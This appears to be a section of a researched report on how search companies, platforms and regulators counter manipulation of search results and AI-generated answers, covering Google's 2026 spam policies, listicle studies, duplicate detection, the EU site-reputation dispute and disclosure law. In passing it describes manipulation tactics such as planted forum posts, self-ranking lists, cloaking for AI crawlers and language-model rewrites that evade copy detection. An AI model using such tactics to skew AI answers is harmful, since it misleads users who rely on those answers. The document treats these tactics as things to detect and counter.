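Search companies can forbid manipulation, use signals that are harder to fake and warn readers when the evidence is thin. Platforms can keep untested accounts out of search results, and regulators can make sellers disclose what they pay for. All of this already happens to some extent. These measures can make cheating harder, but several also create difficulties for honest newcomers or for outsiders who want to check the search engines.

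### Google's rules in 2026

Google's search policies used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. Schwartz prints both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google made the change to clarify that the policies cover all of Google Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates*.

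PPC Land (2026) points out that the change added no new rules. Hidden text, bought links and mass-produced pages were already spam, and the penalty is still a lower rank or removal from the results. Google's guide for website owners describes seeking "inauthentic mentions", such as invented praise in a forum, only as less helpful than it might seem, although PPC Land lists them among the forbidden practices. A company that buys mentions may well be breaking the general ban on manipulation, but no specific rule defines which mentions count.

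Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. It announces a "spam update" when it notably improves the automated systems. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported that one update finished on June 26, 2026. Google started and finished another in August, according to the site's September report. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that the August update mainly caught mass-produced AI pages. Outsiders often have to infer an update's target from the sites that lose traffic. For example, Google never disclosed the focus of its March update.

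Since April, Google may also use spam reports from the public as grounds for a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. Sites have an incentive to report their competitors. Nine days after announcing the change, Google explained when it would act on these reports.

In October 2026 Google updated its advice to platforms on preventing user-generated spam. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that the advice now names tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Google tells operators to keep pages out of search if people made them only to share through a link. It also suggests an alert for when a few users create a large share of the pages that search engines can index. The update didn't change Google's spam policy, which already covered spammy forum posts and comments.

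None of these rules applies to ChatGPT or Perplexity. According to PPC Land, Microsoft's Bing joined Google in February 2026 in signalling that making separate versions of pages for AI crawlers counts as cloaking, which means showing a search engine something different from what visitors see. OpenAI tells publishers how to admit its crawler and tells users to check citations, but neither instruction discourages ErgoChair from publishing a list that ranks its own chair first.

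Google's John Mueller, who advises website owners, expects low-effort tricks to work until the company's systems can recognise and discount them (interview summarised in Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Self-ranking lists are the best-documented test of that prediction so far.

### Have self-ranking lists stopped working?

In June 2026 Ray published a study of 100 business queries such as "best help desk software". Ray used stored copies of Google's AI Overviews from April 15, May 15 and June 8, and separated the sources each overview cited from the brands it recommended. Eighty queries produced an overview. The overviews cited 323 self-ranking lists, and in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that had published the list. For "best survey software", Google cited two lists by Pollfish and recommended four competitors that Pollfish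 had named.

By October, for 100 business-software queries, 83% of citations to self-ranking lists came without a recommendation, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Ray also found that AI Overviews were citing such lists 38% less. If both figures describe the same queries and period, citations with a recommendation fell by roughly two thirds, from 31 of every 100 citations in the spring to about 11 of the 62 that would remain in October.

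The 38% doesn't prove that Google demoted the lists. Overviews may have cited fewer pages of every kind, and some companies have been deleting their lists. Shopify once had more than 100 and appeared to be removing many of them by June. Ray also works with companies that Google has penalised, and benefits when clients think Google is getting stricter. In the examples Ray checked, the brands that Google recommended had far more links and mentions elsewhere, so Google might have left the others out whatever they had published.

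Scrunch, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, used 10,000 pages cited by AI systems to compare answers that cited a brand's own list with answers that didn't. Answers that cited the list mentioned the brand 39% of the time and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 19% and 4% for answers that didn't (Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*). This is compatible with Ray's result, because a list can fail most of the time and still help. The difference may also be partly due to topic, since an engine that cites a company's list is probably answering a question about what that company sells.

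The evidence from ordinary search is also mixed. Ray examined more than 40 sites that began losing traffic around January 20, 2026. Many had hundreds or thousands of self-ranking lists, usually alongside other mass-produced pages. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) tracked a fixed set of 2,400 queries and found no such decline for companies' lists in general. PPC Land reports that the median traffic of these lists had risen by 38% since January. Google may have acted against a small group of extreme publishers and left the format alone.

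Publishers are already adjusting: companies in the same industry increasingly name one another in their lists, which Search Engine Journal compares to the old practice of exchanging links. A filter that discounts only self-praise would miss these mentions. Indig also cites data from the agency Seer Interactive in which ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026, while Wikipedia and Reddit gained the lost share. If that shift lasts, sellers will have more reason to post on Reddit instead of writing lists.

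### Hidden signals, combined signals and reputation

Search companies can hide their engines' signals or change them often, so that what publishers learn soon goes out of date. Chen and Koudas's data suggest that ChatGPT's search already has some of this protection, whether or not OpenAI intended it. But companies that sell GEO services query the engines all day and can work out a good deal from the answers. Google also gives site owners a report on how their pages perform in its AI features, which they can use to find technical faults or to see which manipulative tricks worked.

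Secrecy probably hinders researchers more. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries without its express permission, including collecting results to check rankings. A university team that wants to know whether AI Overviews favour sponsored pages needs thousands of results, so it has to ask permission from the company it is auditing. Google reportedly shows altered results to suspected rank trackers, so a team that doesn't ask may also collect misleading data.

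Combining many signals forces a fraud to fake all of them, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition implies. Suppose testing chairs costs a reviewer $3,000 and produces five signals: measurements, photographs, detailed prose, links from other reviewers and returning readers. If each costs $800 to fake, a fraud has to spend $4,000, and honest testing is cheaper. If a language model and an image generator cut the cost of faking the first three to $10 each, faking all five costs only $1,630. An engine would need many more $10 signals to make honest testing cheaper again, but one more signal that software can't produce might be enough. The drawback of combining signals is that some honest publishers lack one of them, so a careful reviewer who takes no photographs would rank lower.

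Reputation is often proposed as a signal that software can't produce, since ten years of newspaper coverage can't be faked quickly. But relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose an established chair reviewer has 100 links and a new one has a single link. People find reviewers through the search engine, so assume that each further link goes to one of the two with a probability equal to its current share of the links. The newcomer's expected share then stays at 1/101 however many links are added, even if its reviews are better.

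An engine could correct for this by occasionally citing an unknown site and checking how readers respond. Some readers would get worse answers during the trial, and spammers could keep registering new sites to get more trials. Spammers can also pay an established site to host their pages, which is the practice at issue between Google and the European Commission.

### Copies, forum posts and warnings

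When thirteen pages repeat one claim, an engine should ask how many independent sources it really has. Statisticians have a standard formula for a similar problem. If n measurements have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Liu and colleagues' $14 order produced 13 posts. With a correlation of 0.9, they would count as 1.1 sources. An engine can't observe the true correlation, so it has to estimate it from shared wording, dates and accounts, much as Tang and colleagues did when they traced the Chinese network. If the vendor has a language model rewrite every post and spreads them over a month, the estimate might fall to 0.2, and the same posts would count as 3.8 sources.

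Detecting copies is still worth the computation because it makes crude repetition useless and gives the vendor more work. It also seldom harms honest publishers, since newspapers that reprint the same agency report should count as roughly one source anyway.

**User-generated content.** Google has long suggested that platforms keep posts by new users out of search until those users have built up a reputation (*Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform*). This removes much of the reward for creating an account just to promote something, but it also gives spammers a reason to buy old accounts or to post harmlessly for a few months first.

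An engine can go further and avoid forums altogether, as OpenAI's research agent nearly did in the Cornell study. But this would exclude much of the experience Alice needs, because somebody who has used an ErgoChair for three years is more likely to write about it on Reddit than anywhere else. Demoting individual pages doesn't work well for forums either. If Google demotes a whole thread because of one planted comment, the honest comments disappear with it. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell study as evidence that enforcement at the source is difficult.

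An engine could also tell users when its evidence is weak, as some already do. Ray saw an AI Overview warn that the SEO field was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts", and Claude often gives a similar warning when asked for the best SEO experts. An engine that did this systematically might tell Alice that every page about a chair comes from its manufacturer, or decline to recommend a chair based on fewer than three independent sources.

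This approach doesn't require the engine to determine who is lying, and it helps most in data voids, where planted content has done best. But the warning would also appear on every honest new product, and people stop reading warnings they see all the time. Companies may not like it, since an assistant that often expresses uncertainty looks worse than a competitor whose answers sound confident. And if the engine counts pages without checking for copies, a seller can pass the threshold by publishing copies for a few dollars.

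Citation rules designed for stability are useful in fewer cases, because the linear rule in Dekel and colleagues' model guarantees stability only if the engine uses every document. A shopping site comparing the descriptions of its own 40 chairs could meet that condition, but a seller could satisfy the rule as easily with a false description as with a true one.

### The dispute over borrowed reputation

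Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site. This is a sensible proxy, but it lets an outside company pay a respected newspaper to host its reviews, which then get a rank that the company's own site would take years to earn.

Google's March 2024 ban on site reputation abuse targets this practice, and its reviewers began enforcing the ban that May. The rule, now called the site reputation policy, allows sponsored articles and affiliate links unless they are there mainly to exploit the site's search ranking. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes publishers' complaint that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organisations, and that a manual action could remove one from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation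 into the policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts what the largest technology platforms may do and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Since August 30, 2026, a manual action under Google's site reputation policy has affected only search results outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google announced the change on August 28. Inside the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Casino pages on a medical site would then compete with other casino pages. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that the same page can therefore appear in search results in Berlin but not in Boston.

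Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could prevent the company from dealing with real threats to its search results. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a decision, and eligible ones can then take the dispute to mediation.

The two approaches create different incentives. Suppose a sponsored section costs $20,000 a year to produce. It earns $100,000 if it borrows the newspaper's rank and $30,000 if it ranks on its own merits, as it would on an unknown site. Its profit without borrowing is therefore $10,000. Let p be the chance that Google detects the borrowing.

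| Where | What detection does | Expected profit from borrowing | Borrowing beats the honest profit if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the EEA | The section disappears from the results | $80,000 − $100,000p | p is below 70% |
| Inside the EEA | The section ranks on its own merits | $80,000 − $70,000p | p is below 100% |

Imperfect detection can still deter a publisher in Boston, but a publisher in Berlin loses nothing by trying, because the worst outcome is that the section ranks on its own merits. The calculation also assumes that Google's European approach works better than it does. Google says that separation isn't automatic and that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals.

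The case for the European approach is that Google makes mistakes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sponsored sections are abusive. If reviewers catch 90% of them but also act against 2% of the honest ones (both rates are invented), they penalise 180 abusive sections and 196 honest ones. A manual action removes all of an honest section's search traffic, whereas separation does it little harm if its content is good. Even a low error rate matters when most of the sections under review are honest, and a publisher can hardly turn to another search engine of the same size.

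Google's reviewers also rely on proxies. They look at whether a section's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether somebody takes responsibility for the text, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, an unsigned article about CBD oil that duplicates a marketplace's text would probably lead to a manual action outside the EEA. A signed, original cooking column with affiliate links probably wouldn't.

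Publishing these factors gives honest newspapers guidance, but anyone else can use the same list to imitate them. Matching typefaces are easy to produce, and a language model can write a different version of the same advertisement for every host. A statement of editorial responsibility is better evidence, because a newspaper that makes one can suffer for it if the article turns out to be false.

None of this was mainly about AI answers, but Google's AI features retrieve pages through its core ranking systems. A sponsored review of ErgoChair's products may therefore now be more likely to reach the model when somebody searches from Berlin. Researchers could test this by running the same queries from both cities, if Google allows it.

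### Paid placement and the law

American and European law already cover much hidden promotion. If ErgoChair pays a magazine $2,000 for a place in its list of the best office chairs, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects the magazine, like anyone else paid to endorse a product, to disclose the payment. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews and barred companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans sellers from disguising paid promotion as editorial content or posing as consumers. It also requires search services to disclose when a company has paid for a higher rank.

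These laws fit AI answers imperfectly. ErgoChair doesn't present the list on its own website as independent, so it may break no law by putting its own chair first. The engine received no money for the magazine's list, so the duty to disclose paid rankings doesn't clearly apply to the engine. And if the magazine prints "sponsored" above the list, as it should, the engine may still drop the word when it summarises the page, so that Alice doesn't know ErgoChair paid even though everybody followed the rules.

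A partial remedy could follow Google's rule on paid links. Publishers may sell links if they mark them as sponsored in the page's code, and Google can then ignore those links when it ranks pages. A similar mark for paid passages would let an answer engine leave them out or repeat the label in its answer. In July 2026 Google took a small step in this direction with a new guideline on fake reviews and reviews with undisclosed incentives.

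A mark helps only if publishers use it, and those who sell placements secretly won't. Growth Memo, the newsletter in which Indig published the study of lists, notes that Google can't detect such payments because they are made in private. Regulators can demand invoices and emails, but they are slow, and a small vendor in another country may be beyond their reach. Disclosure law is therefore more likely to change how large magazines and well-known brands behave than how the anonymous accounts in Tang and colleagues' data do.

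### Proposals for governing AI answers

Wen and colleagues argue in their ICML paper that governance should cover the finished answer as well as individual web pages. They want easier ways to contest an answer, disclosures that are rarely wrong about commercial influence, outside audits of what influences answers, and measurements of how long optimised content stays in them.

**Contesting an answer.** An engine could let readers see the sources it rejected, or let a reviewer object when an answer misrepresents a test. The European appeals process for the site reputation policy is a limited precedent. But spammers would appeal too, and an explanation detailed enough to help an honest publisher would also reveal part of the ranking system. Large companies would probably use the process most because they can pay people to do it.

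**Disclosure.** Wen and colleagues ask for high precision, meaning that when an engine labels something as commercial, it should almost always be right. This protects honest publishers from false accusations but leaves many paid pages unlabelled. Suppose 10 of 100 pages are paid for, and an engine correctly labels four of them. Six of the 96 unlabelled pages are still paid for, so a missing label lowers the chance of payment only from 10% to 6.3%. Readers might take it to mean that nobody paid.

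**Outside audits.** An auditor would need to find out whether a page changed an answer. An engine's operator can test this by removing the page and running the question again. Outsiders can't remove other people's pages, so they have to publish test pages, as Liu and colleagues did, or get help from the company. Either method may need hundreds of repetitions because answers vary between runs. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large search engines when they study certain risks to society, which may be a better basis for audits than the company's permission.

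Most academic tests ask a question once, shortly after a page is edited. Companies that sell promotion care whether their clients still appear in answers a month later, and anyone measuring the harm should too. Doubao, for example, still cited articles four days after Liu and colleagues had deleted them. A regulator could compare engines by how quickly they stop citing a page after its publisher withdraws it, though a short delay would reveal little about how many false pages an engine had cited.

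Martinez adds that engines should publish totals showing how concentrated and how varied their sources are. This would help reveal whether a few large sites were crowding out everyone else, without exposing individual signals. But the totals could also become a target. An engine under pressure to show variety could improve its figures by citing more obscure sites without checking any of them.

Martinez also warns regulators against setting a fixed list of approved page formats, because the engines change too quickly, and prefers criteria such as truthfulness, disclosure and a means of redress. These criteria would stay relevant for longer than a rule about FAQ blocks, but they are harder to apply. An official can check a page's format in seconds but may need a laboratory test to check a claim that a chair holds 150 kg.
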